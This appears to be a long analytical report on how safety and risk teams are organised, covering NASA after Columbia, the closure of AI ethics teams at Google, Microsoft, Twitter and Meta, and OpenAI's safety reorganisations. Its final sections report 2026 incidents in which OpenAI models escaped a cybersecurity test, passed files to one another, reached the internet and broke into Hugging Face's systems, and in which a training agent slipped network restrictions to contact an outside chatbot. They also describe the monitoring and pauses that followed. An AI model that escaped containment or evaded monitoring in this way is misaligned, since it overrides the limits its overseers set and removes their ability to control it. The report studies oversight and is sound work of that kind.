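David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how complex organisations fail, advised the investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Staff for the US Congress, which wanted to check NASA's plans, later asked him how to design a good safety organisation. Woods (2012) admits in *How to design a safety organization* that the question caught him off guard.

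He thought such teams face two problems, which he called "cold water and an empty gun". The cold water is the questions they ask, which stop work and annoy everyone who has a deadline. The gun is empty because the safety staff have little to offer when managers ask how to fix the problem and still deliver. Over time, managers start to bypass the team because it can only object.

Woods's answer is four requirements.

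- **Independent.** The team challenges senior management's assumptions about risk. It has its own funding, and its leaders are chosen by, and answer to, people outside the normal chain of command.
- **Involved.** It takes part in selected everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting exceptions to them and judging whether something is ready to launch.
- **Informed.** It actively finds out how people really do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine.
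- **Informative.** It uses what it learns to direct attention and money to the weakest points.

Woods says that these requirements conflict. A team that sits in every project meeting gets to know the project's staff, hears why the deadline matters and may start to see the plan as its own, but one that stays away to keep its detachment learns about problems late. Woods also warns that giving safety staff a voice at the top can leave them "quite disconnected from operations", and that managers who feel threatened may keep them busy counting things that do not matter.

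He does not think anyone can remove this conflict, and hopes at best for "constructive tension". The team should have enough money of its own to pay for improvements, such as training staff to respond to unexpected faults. Engineers have more reason to tell the safety team about a problem early if they expect help rather than just a delay.

All this is a lot to ask of senior managers. Woods noticed that he was asking an organisation's leaders to pay for a separate group whose job was to question their decisions. They would also have to protect its budget when money was shortest, because that is when people cut corners.

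Woods supports the design with an analogy to fisheries. Each boat gains by catching more fish, but together the boats may destroy the stock. Similarly, each manager gains a little time by using up some of the safety margin. The usual remedy is a central authority that gives orders, but the political economist Elinor Ostrom found that this often worked badly and that communities did better with several overlapping authorities. The analogy is untested, and a safety margin, unlike a fishing catch, can shrink to nothing without anyone noticing. Woods's four requirements are a proposal based on studies of accidents, and nobody has compared organisations that meet all of them with others that do not.

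### NASA's safety staff before and after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, some engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended the relevant meetings but did not press the engineers' concerns. They depended for resources on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check, and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. In Woods's terms, they were involved in the meetings but neither independent nor well informed.

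Woods describes a cycle in which safety staff speak up after an accident, the memory fades, and pressure to deliver takes over again. He thinks NASA went through this cycle before it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and again before it lost Columbia in 2003. The influence a team gains from a disaster is therefore a poor guide to how much it will have ten years later.

The investigators recommended a technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. They also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. Headquarters is outside the shuttle programme, but it has its own budgets and political promises to keep. Woods would make the safety team's funding independent of headquarters too.

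NASA set up a technical authority and a new engineering and safety centre, whose staff could run their own tests instead of relying on the programme's figures. It also hired BST, a safety consultancy, to assess its culture and recommend how to change it.

A disagreement tested NASA's new arrangements in June 2006, at the review before the second shuttle flight since the accident. The chief safety officer and the chief engineer both went on record against launching because of the risk from foam on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched in July and landed safely.

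In 2003 the engineers' worries had faded out in lower-level meetings before reaching the top of the agency, but in 2006 the objections were on record and Griffin had to overrule them in his own name. His decision therefore doesn't prove that the safety staff still had no power. The safe landing doesn't show who was right, because even a launch with a one in a hundred chance of disaster usually ends well.

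### What follows for a veto over product launches

The main effect of a veto is that the product manager has to persuade the risk team, or find somebody who can overrule it, instead of the team having to persuade the product manager to delay. In almost every firm somebody can overrule the team, even if it is only the chief executive or the board, so in practice a veto is the power to send a decision to more senior people.

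A veto that sends disputed decisions to senior executives is worth having, particularly if whoever overrules the risk team has to do so in writing. But its value depends on who those executives are. At HBOS, a risk director with a veto would have sent the disputed loans to executives whom the bank assessed for their optimism.

A risk team whose only power is a veto could also lose its colleagues' goodwill, even if it uses the veto correctly. Suppose the team believes that a product has a 5% chance of causing €400 million of harm, and that a delay costing €10 million would remove the danger. The expected harm is €20 million, so the team is right to delay. But 19 times out of 20 the product would have caused no harm, and colleagues will see only the €10 million cost. Even after ten such vetoes, all of them correct, there is a 60% chance that none of them prevented any harm.

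This is why the daily work that Woods and the two-bank study describe matters. If a team owns a standard that product managers know in advance, most problems never require a veto. If it can also lend an engineer for two weeks to fix a fault, the manager has a reason to call early. And a team can more easily explain an unpopular delay if senior executives already use its reports.

Independence matters most for the few cases that remain. People whose launches the head of risk may stop should not decide whether that person is promoted, which in a technology firm probably means involving the board. Anthropic, for example, has a trust outside its management that elects some of its directors.

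### Where banks and spaceflight differ from software firms

Banks lose their own money when a loan goes bad, at least at first, and can measure the loss. A software firm may make money from a product that harms other people, so its risk team cannot always appeal to the firm's own interest. The link between strong risk managers and better returns may well be weaker in software firms, but no studies like those of banks have tested this.

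The shuttle flew a few times a year, and each launch had a date and a formal review and could not be called back, so there was a clear moment of decision. Software firms may change a product every day. A risk team that could veto only the product's launch would miss a harmful feature added in an update three weeks later, so it would also need a say over significant changes and how many people receive them at once.

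A firm can often withdraw software within minutes, which weakens the case for a veto over minor features. It may be more sensible to release such a feature to a small group, watch the results and let the risk team switch it off. This argument does not apply to harm that happens faster than the firm can notice it, or to an AI model whose files anyone can download, because the firm cannot get those copies back.

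NASA's technical authority also had detailed engineering requirements to defend. Ali and colleagues found that AI ethics workers often have no agreed standard to point to. If a veto isn't based on an agreed standard, a product manager can dismiss it as one person's opinion. Before asking for the power to block launches, a risk team might do better to get senior managers to agree on what results would justify using it, at a time when no product is waiting to launch.

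## When a team is broken up and its work spread out, is the work lost?

When technology firms close a risk team, they usually say that product teams have taken on its work, or that the work is now everyone's job. This can be a polite description of a cut, but it can also be true. Some companies have shrunk their sustainability departments after other employees learned to do those departments' work.

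### The case for spreading the work out

People in a separate team may hear about a product too late, or give advice that nobody has to follow. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers, nearly all of them at technology companies, about possible harms from their own work. One worked on AI models that write descriptions of images. By the time the researcher had published a paper on the models' limitations, the product team had built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal. Another described developers who put facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers, despite guidelines from the research group. The developers reported to a general manager outside research, so "they can basically ignore us", the researcher said.

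An analyst sitting with the developers would probably have heard about both plans earlier. A colleague's objection in a planning meeting is also harder to ignore than a guideline from another department, because somebody in the room has to answer it. A third researcher wanted to take part in the early meetings where a product team decided how to use the research.

Practitioners in an earlier study wanted something similar. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations in late 2019. One arrangement they found helpful was for teams to share accountability across a product's whole life. Asked about an ideal future, interviewees wanted the work built into everything product teams do, and most also wanted a compulsory review before any new feature came out.

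### The case against

If each reviewer sees only one product, nobody may notice a pattern across products. Suppose a firm has eight products with one reviewer each, and five of the reviewers find the same fault. If that fault normally turns up in one product in ten, none of the five has much reason for alarm. But someone comparing all eight products would see that the faults probably share a cause, such as a flawed dataset, because chance alone would produce five or more of them only about once in 2,300 times. Deng and colleagues found that documentation standards differed between teams, which might make this comparison difficult even for a reviewer who wanted to make it.

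Reviewers who join a product team may also lose the standing to object. Several people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues thought their own seniority was why others listened to their concerns. When a firm dissolves a team, the team's junior members lose the senior colleague who could speak for them.

Shared responsibility is also easy to leave to someone else. One of Rakova's interviewees kept facing the question "Whose job is this?" Many researchers in the study by Deng, Barocas and Vaughan thought product teams should deal with any harm the research caused. Many also complained that other teams ignored their advice about harm.

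Skill is lost more slowly. According to Deng and colleagues, people learn much of this work on the job, from mentors and peers. After a team is split up, its experts keep what they know, but they have fewer people to learn from and nobody in particular to train. The firm might not notice the loss for two or three years, until those experts start to leave.

The case against breaking up a central team seems stronger to me than the case for it, though the two don't really conflict. Firms have good reasons to place analysts beside engineers, but those reasons don't justify removing the central team. Research on corporate privacy that Rakova and colleagues cite recommends both a specialist who works across the company and more expertise within each business unit. Having both costs more, which may be why firms choose one.

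### When a smaller department can mean success

Sustainability and corporate social responsibility (CSR) managers, who oversee a company's effects on society and the environment, faced the same question earlier. *Reconsidering the 'Symmetry' Between Institutionalization and Professionalization* (Risi and Wickert, 2017) draws on 85 interviews conducted at large German and Swiss multinationals between 2012 and 2014, 67 of them with CSR managers. Many of the managers expected to work themselves out of a job. "My job will become obsolete," one said, because success would mean CSR was part of the company's DNA.

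In the early stages, a company needed corporate social responsibility (CSR) managers because nobody else knew how to do the work. The managers taught purchasing, personnel and accounting staff to do it themselves, and past a certain point those departments no longer needed them. Risi and Wickert call this shift a "compensation effect", in which other professionals gain influence over the work as the CSR managers lose it.

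| Company | What happened to the specialists | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Staff fell from nine to six | CSR managers did more auditing, a sign of an advanced programme |
| Company with an investment business | The department shrank by half | Operations took over performance data, personnel the awareness campaigns and financial analysts the investment side |
| Transport company | The CSR manager stopped reporting to top management | The company set up a group to monitor its environmental impact |
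| Consumer goods and retail company | Two people moved to marketing, but the department gained two new posts | It took on hazardous chemicals in textiles and data privacy |

At another company, management closed the department, arguing that the relevant business units could do most of its jobs more efficiently. The retailer's department kept its size and its line to the chief executive during company-wide budget cuts, because its head had found new problems that nobody else knew how to handle.

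Many companies have also added a sustainability executive to the top management team, some after a crisis and others to pursue opportunities they might have missed. Many soon removed the post. Attention to sustainability could continue after the executive was gone if he or she had first set up formal processes and performance targets.

This evidence shows that closure can mean success, but not how often it does. For their follow-up interviews, Risi and Wickert chose people whose earlier answers suggested that their influence might be shrinking. They also judged how firmly a company had adopted CSR by signs such as reports, working groups and audits, rather than by whether it polluted less or treated workers better. Such signs can mislead, as when Volkswagen published sustainability reports for years before admitting in 2015 that it had cheated on diesel emissions tests. Managers who have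 lost staff also have a reason to describe the loss as a sign that their work succeeded.

Work that survives can become narrower. BSR's *The CSO at a Crossroads*, based on interviews with 31 chief sustainability officers in 2024, found that companies had built the role into governance and compliance. It warned that the officers might focus on compliance and neglect innovation and foresight.

AI ethics teams could reasonably claim this kind of success if their colleagues had already learned the work. In late 2019, though, most of the organisations in Rakova's study acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Regular testing and settled procedures appear mostly in studies published since 2023. Generative AI then made the work harder, since practitioners struggled to define a fair output for a model that can produce almost anything. The closures of 2022 and 2023 therefore came when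 product teams still had a lot to learn.

### Google brought its teams together

Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, within three months. They had reported to Samy Bengio, a research manager they considered an ally, according to Fortune's *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted* (2021). Gebru left in December 2020 after she and Google disagreed about a paper she had co-written, which warned of risks from large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

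Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) reported that Mitchell then used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and told Fortune (2021) that she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data.

That same week, Google put ten research teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell* reported that Croak would answer directly to Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups after months of chaos. Bengio lost some of his responsibilities and resigned in April.

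Google planned to expand its AI ethics team instead of spreading the work out. In May 2021 Croak announced a plan to double the research staff to 200, which implies about 100 at the time, but she gave no timetable (Tech Brew, 2021). A year later, a former member of the Ethical AI team said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said the teams were still growing. *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (Tech Brew, 2022) also reported that two people from the team had joined the research institute Gebru founded.

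In 2024 Google moved its responsible AI teams again, into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building its models. The work has therefore survived, but that does not show whether staff can criticise the company's main products, and the trouble began with a paper about the kind of model Google now sells.

### Microsoft kept the people who write the rules

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It was part of the group that researched and built AI services, according to *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules. A former employee said the team helped product developers work out how to apply those rules, according to Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023).

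In October 2022 a reorganisation left the team with about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in Microsoft. 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team* reports that John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the remaining members that the team was not disappearing but "evolving". On 6 March 2023 they learned over Zoom that it was closing, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 employees.

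*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the Platformer story that broke the news, reported that staff thought Microsoft now had no dedicated team to tie its principles closely to product design. Microsoft replied in a statement, reproduced in Futurism's *Ethics Smethics*, that over six years it had added people to its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI. It said these people, "along with all of us at Microsoft", were accountable for putting the principles into practice.

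Both accounts can be true. Up to three-quarters of the team's original 30 members may have carried on with related work elsewhere in Microsoft. In May 2023 the company said nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. That is far more people than the team ever had, but the total does not show how many did the team's particular job of sitting down with designers before a product took shape.

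The Office had shown some influence before the team was cut. In June 2022, as Microsoft introduced the Office's new standard, the company withdrew a feature that was supposed to infer people's emotions from their faces. Research has continued since the cuts, and five of the nine researchers who wrote the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues worked at Microsoft Research. It is encouraging that they publish criticism of how companies handle responsible AI, although they cannot stop a launch by publishing a paper.

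### Twitter and Meta

Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked on Rakova's study while at Accenture, led Twitter's small machine learning ethics team from 2021. That year the team found that Twitter's automatic photo-cropping tool slightly favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photos in its phone apps as a result.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its employees the next month, including all but one member of the ethics team. He attributed the layoffs to losses of more than $4 million a day and did not claim that others would take over the team's work. The company, now called X, has no known successor to the team, whose published research is mainly what remains. Of the four cases, this is the closest to outright closure.

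Meta closed two teams. One of them, Responsible Innovation, had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who advised product teams on possible harms to society. Meta disbanded it in September 2022 while cutting costs. The company said that it remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it did not guarantee them jobs.

In November 2023 Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team, which had worked on problems such as bias in its models. A restructuring had already shrunk the team. Most remaining members joined the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. OpenAI later gave similar explanations for closing safety teams.

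The move had the main advantage of spreading the work out, because it put Meta's experts close to the engineers while the company was racing to release new models. It also made them part of the group whose products most needed checking. Neither team exists in 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell which of their tasks anyone still does.

### What closures do to the people who stay

When a team's work is spread out, the company relies on individuals to raise problems, and closing the team may make them more reluctant to do so. One of the 25 researchers whom Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed said earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged them and their colleagues from telling managers about possible harms.

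This evidence is thin because it comes from one person, who was also speaking for colleagues, and the study does not identify the employer. Other participants kept quiet for reasons unrelated to layoffs. For example, a junior researcher worried that people under 18 might misuse a face-swapping tool, but said nothing because the manager was excited about it and the researcher did not want to be a "buzz killer".

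Still, the account is plausible because people who have just watched colleagues lose their jobs have good reason to be careful. If the effect is common, a firm that closes its ethics team starts to depend on individuals to speak up when they are least likely to do so.

### Four things to check

If a firm says its product teams have taken over the work, a reader can check for a named owner, protected staff time, power to delay a launch and a written record. Woods's four requirements describe a good safety team, but they can also apply where no separate team exists.

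The owner of the work has to be a particular person, because a whole group can't be held responsible for a missed review. Deng and colleagues found that it was often unclear who owned even the documentation. Each product can have a different owner, but someone should also be responsible for comparing products.

Protected time matters because people otherwise do the work voluntarily, on top of their jobs. Of the 26 people in Rakova's study, 11 did it outside their official roles, and many volunteers at one organisation had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Staff with a formal role also need time that a product manager cannot take back before a deadline.

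A realistic requirement is that the owner can delay a launch until a named senior executive decides. At a machine learning conference workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented early results, several groups wanted a veto that nobody could overrule. Few companies would agree to that, and the people at the workshop had chosen to come because they cared about the subject.

The written record should include the concern, the decision and the reason for it, and someone outside the product team should be able to check it later. One researcher told Deng, Barocas and Vaughan that workplace discussion of harms was often "side chatter". Such conversations leave no record that people can check after an accident to find out who knew what.

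A firm needs all four. An owner without time will sign forms without reading them, and one who has time but cannot delay anything may find problems without getting them fixed. The table applies the test to what is publicly known about the four firms after their reorganisations.

| Firm | Named owner | Protected time | Power to delay | Checkable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, Croak from 2021 | Yes, although the promised growth is disputed | Not shown | Partly, in published research |
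| Microsoft | Yes for the rules, unclear for each product | Yes for just over a third of its responsible AI staff | Some before the cuts, through the Office's rules; not shown since | Partly, in reports that Microsoft writes itself |
| Twitter | None known | None known | None known | Only research from before the layoffs |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Not shown | Little from the two former teams |

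On this evidence, Microsoft did best at preserving the work, even though it closed its team, because it kept a central office with rules to enforce. Google kept more of its structure, but its record is harder to trust after the dispute over Gebru's paper. Whether the work survived at Meta is unclear, because the company may have had arrangements that it did not publish. Meta could settle the question by naming a product that one of its reassigned experts delayed and the executive who agreed to the delay.

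## What happened to OpenAI's safety, readiness and forecasting teams?

OpenAI has closed or reorganized at least four teams that worked on the dangers or wider effects of advanced AI. In 2026 it also published accounts, with dates, of work it had slowed or stopped for safety reasons. We can compare the two records to examine whether safety work lost influence when the teams were closed or reorganized.

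| Team | Task | Leader | Lifetime | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI systems smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left, and the other members moved to research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | The leader left, and other teams took the staff and projects |
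| Mission Alignment | Promote the company's stated mission | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | The staff moved to other teams, and the leader became chief futurist |
| Preparedness | Assess whether models could cause catastrophes | Several, most recently Dylan Scandinaro | From October 2023 | Disputed since August 2026 |

AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. The Mission Alignment team had seven people when it ended. Reliable headcounts for the other teams are hard to find.

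### Superalignment and the promised fifth of computing power

OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of keeping very capable AI under human control. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, so the team began with a very senior sponsor. In November, he joined the board's vote to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days and Sutskever lost his board seat, which left the team with a weaker sponsor.

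In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than they are.

OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, "over the next four years". Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. Later press reports put the team's share at 1 to 2% of the company's computing power.

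How far that fell short of the pledge depends on what the pledge meant. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. The team could reasonably expect to use 20 of them for four years. But a finance department might read the promise as a fifth of one year's use, spread over four years, which comes to 5 chips. If the company had 300 chips by the following spring, 20 would be about 7% of the total and 5 would be 1.7%. The reported share would be far too small on the first reading and about right on the second. A promise of a fixed number of chips by a fixed date would have left much less room for dispute.

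Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, a day after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, and Leike soon followed. Leike, who had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research teams, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage.

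Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, which is some reason to discount his view of OpenAI's culture. His complaint about computing power is better supported, because Fortune's sources described the same refusals. It also matters more for the team's influence, since a research team without chips can't run the experiments it was set up to run.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

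The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how ready the company and the rest of the world were to handle increasingly capable AI. When Brundage left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. The team's former economics group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The other members joined various teams, and Brundage worked with Achiam on moving some projects to Mission Alignment.

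Mission Alignment was then only a month old. Altman had announced it on 25 September 2024, the same day that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. It was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Achiam reported directly to Altman, but the team lasted only about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved all seven employees elsewhere.

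Any projects that went from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment had to be reassigned twice in under two years. Tasks can get lost in each move without anyone deciding to drop them, and an outsider would now need to trace the work through two sets of teams to learn whether it survived.

There is little public evidence that either team delayed a launch or changed a plan. That may reflect their tasks more than their standing in the company, since promoting a mission, unlike assessing a model, gives a team no obvious occasion to recommend holding a model back.

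### The chief futurist and the economists

Achiam's new job as chief futurist, studying how the world would change in response to AI, was the closest thing OpenAI had to a foresight team. He held it for about half a year and had left by mid-August 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Shell's planners had been at work for about six years when the oil embargo made them famous. Nobody could fairly judge a futurist's work that soon, so the short tenure is better evidence of how patient OpenAI or Achiam was than of how good the work was.

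Economic research lasted longer, but some staff questioned its independence. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two economic researchers had left, and that some staff thought OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings that made AI look bad for the economy. One who left, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should keep studying hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was an actor in the world as well as a research institution. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic work.

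The publications don't settle who was right, because the complaint was about studies that never appeared. In 2023 OpenAI researchers and a co-author estimated that AI language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In September 2025 the company published a comparison of its models with experienced professionals in 44 occupations. These papers show that OpenAI would publish evidence that AI could do people's jobs, but such evidence also helps to sell the product. A study showing that many people had lost their jobs and not found new ones would be a better test of whether the company publishes unfavorable findings.

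OpenAI could answer the complaint by publishing a list of its economists' research questions before they have results. Readers could then see which studies never came out. Without such a list, a team can keep all its staff and publish regularly while its most useful findings stay inside the company.

### Safety and research under one vice president

OpenAI's largest reorganisation of safety staff came in July 2026. According to a Wired report of 10 July, relayed in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke had joined in 2021 and taken over from Lilian Weng in 2024. His work included training models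 to behave safely and testing them for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's Safety Systems team continued, under its third head since 2024. This is easy to miss because press accounts mostly cover the safety teams that ended.

OpenAI's explanation was that safety and research decisions depend on each other. A spokesperson told Business Insider, as 金融界 reported, that good safety decisions require understanding a model's abilities, and good research decisions require understanding its possible dangers. This reasoning has substance in 2026 because some of the danger now arises while a company is still training or testing a model, so a safety team that first sees the model just before launch would be too late to help.

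The drawback is that one executive now has to weigh research progress against safety before anyone more senior hears the argument. That person may settle disagreements that two executives would have taken to the chief executive. HBOS had the same problem while its risk department reported to the finance director.

Stan notes that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years. The repetition may mean that the first change did not achieve what the company wanted. Each reshuffle also breaks the kind of personal contacts that the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study relied on.

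### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in October 2023, with Aleksander Madry as its first head, to track whether the company's models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, among other dangers. OpenAI (2023) also described plans for a Preparedness Framework, which would publish rules on which abilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. Madry moved to another job in July 2024, and others led the work until OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

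In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) was among the articles that repeated the claim. OpenAI denied it the next day. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. TNW conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

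Both sides say that different senior people are responsible for different dangers. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower subject, the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The two sides disagree mainly about whether three specialists are still a team when they share a boss but their former leader has moved to other work.

The distinction matters in practice because someone has to notice when a model becomes dangerous by combining biology and hacking skills that would not be dangerous separately. Jain could do this, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. Heidecke's job had already included preparedness evaluations, so having the head of safety in charge of them is not new. But OpenAI no longer seems to have someone below that level whose whole job is to look across the subjects. It could largely end the dispute by naming whoever now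 does this.

The available evidence suggests that Preparedness was partly absorbed. The team has changed, but its tasks have owners and a common manager, which is much better than what is known about Twitter or Meta.

### Why the counts differ

TNW calls Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Adding Mission Alignment, which TNW leaves out, brings the total to four, or three if OpenAI's denial about Preparedness is accepted.

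Three is the safer count of the teams OpenAI has ended, as long as it refers to Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, because nobody disputes that OpenAI ended those. Some would count two, arguing that Mission Alignment was not really a safety team because it dealt more with the company's purpose than with particular dangers. The July merger shouldn't be counted, because it changed who the safety staff report to without ending a team.

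All three teams whose closure is undisputed were absorbed into other parts of OpenAI, at least officially. None had lasted five years, the median lifespan of corporate venture units, although it is unclear when AGI Readiness was founded.

### The slowdown of Astra

The best evidence that OpenAI's safety work still had influence is the company's announcement on 7 August 2026, in the week after Preparedness is supposed to have ended, that it would slow the development of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on experts' assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities.

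Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A model rated "High", one level down, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

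OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

The Astra delay is an example of how a risk team's analysis is supposed to work. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, long before Astra was awaiting launch, so staff had an agreed standard, which AI ethics workers usually lack. A White House official confirmed part of the account, telling Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

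Outsiders can't measure the delay because OpenAI had not made the release date public. Announcing that a model may be too good at hacking also advertises it, and OpenAI has since released Astra. Still, OpenAI did postpone the launch, and it gave up research time to do so.

August is too soon to tell whether splitting up Preparedness did harm, because the people who ran the tests had presumably learned their methods under the old arrangement. Any damage will probably show when those people leave or when a danger appears that doesn't fit clearly within one subject.

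### The breach that came first

In July, the month before OpenAI tested Astra, its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises OpenAI's account. The models left files for one another on an internal service for fetching software components, although OpenAI had meant to keep the models apart. They also used the service to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI started treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

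In that account, a failing server seems to have revealed the breach before any safety monitor did. According to TNW, the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it, so its early part may be worse than a July incident suggests. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own reports on the incident, which makes it easier to check than most company incidents.

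An unreleased model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the breach. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capabilities. If the unreleased model also belonged at that level, the framework did not yet require special safeguards during its development. In that case, the rule that later slowed Astra would not have prevented the breach, even though the breach made that slowdown look necessary.

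OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra tests, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

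The new rules covered more than the old framework. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools by models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

That figure is 20% of the computing power used by the monitored work, whereas Superalignment was promised 20% of a larger total. If the monitored work used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would take another 6%. That would still be several times what Superalignment reportedly received. OpenAI may therefore use more computing power for safety now than when it had the Superalignment team, although monitoring today's models is a different job from working out how to control much more capable ones.

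### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

That was slow by the standard OpenAI had written a month earlier, which expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was a false alarm. OpenAI may have classed this alert as less serious, or the reviewers may have needed time to see what had happened, but in either case OpenAI was much better at detecting the activity than at stopping it.

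The company then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reasoning: its safety case, a written argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the agent had just shown that it could.

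An incident prompted this pause, but earlier analysis helped determine its scope. Staff had written down what they were relying on in a safety case, so they could see that the same assumption might be false for other runs. Without that document, managers could have fixed the gap, restarted the one affected run and considered the matter closed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any such training run continues.

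### Who made these decisions?

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Named decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| July: halt to some research runs | The Hugging Face incident | None |
| 7 August: slowdown of Astra | Internal tests and experts' assessments | None |
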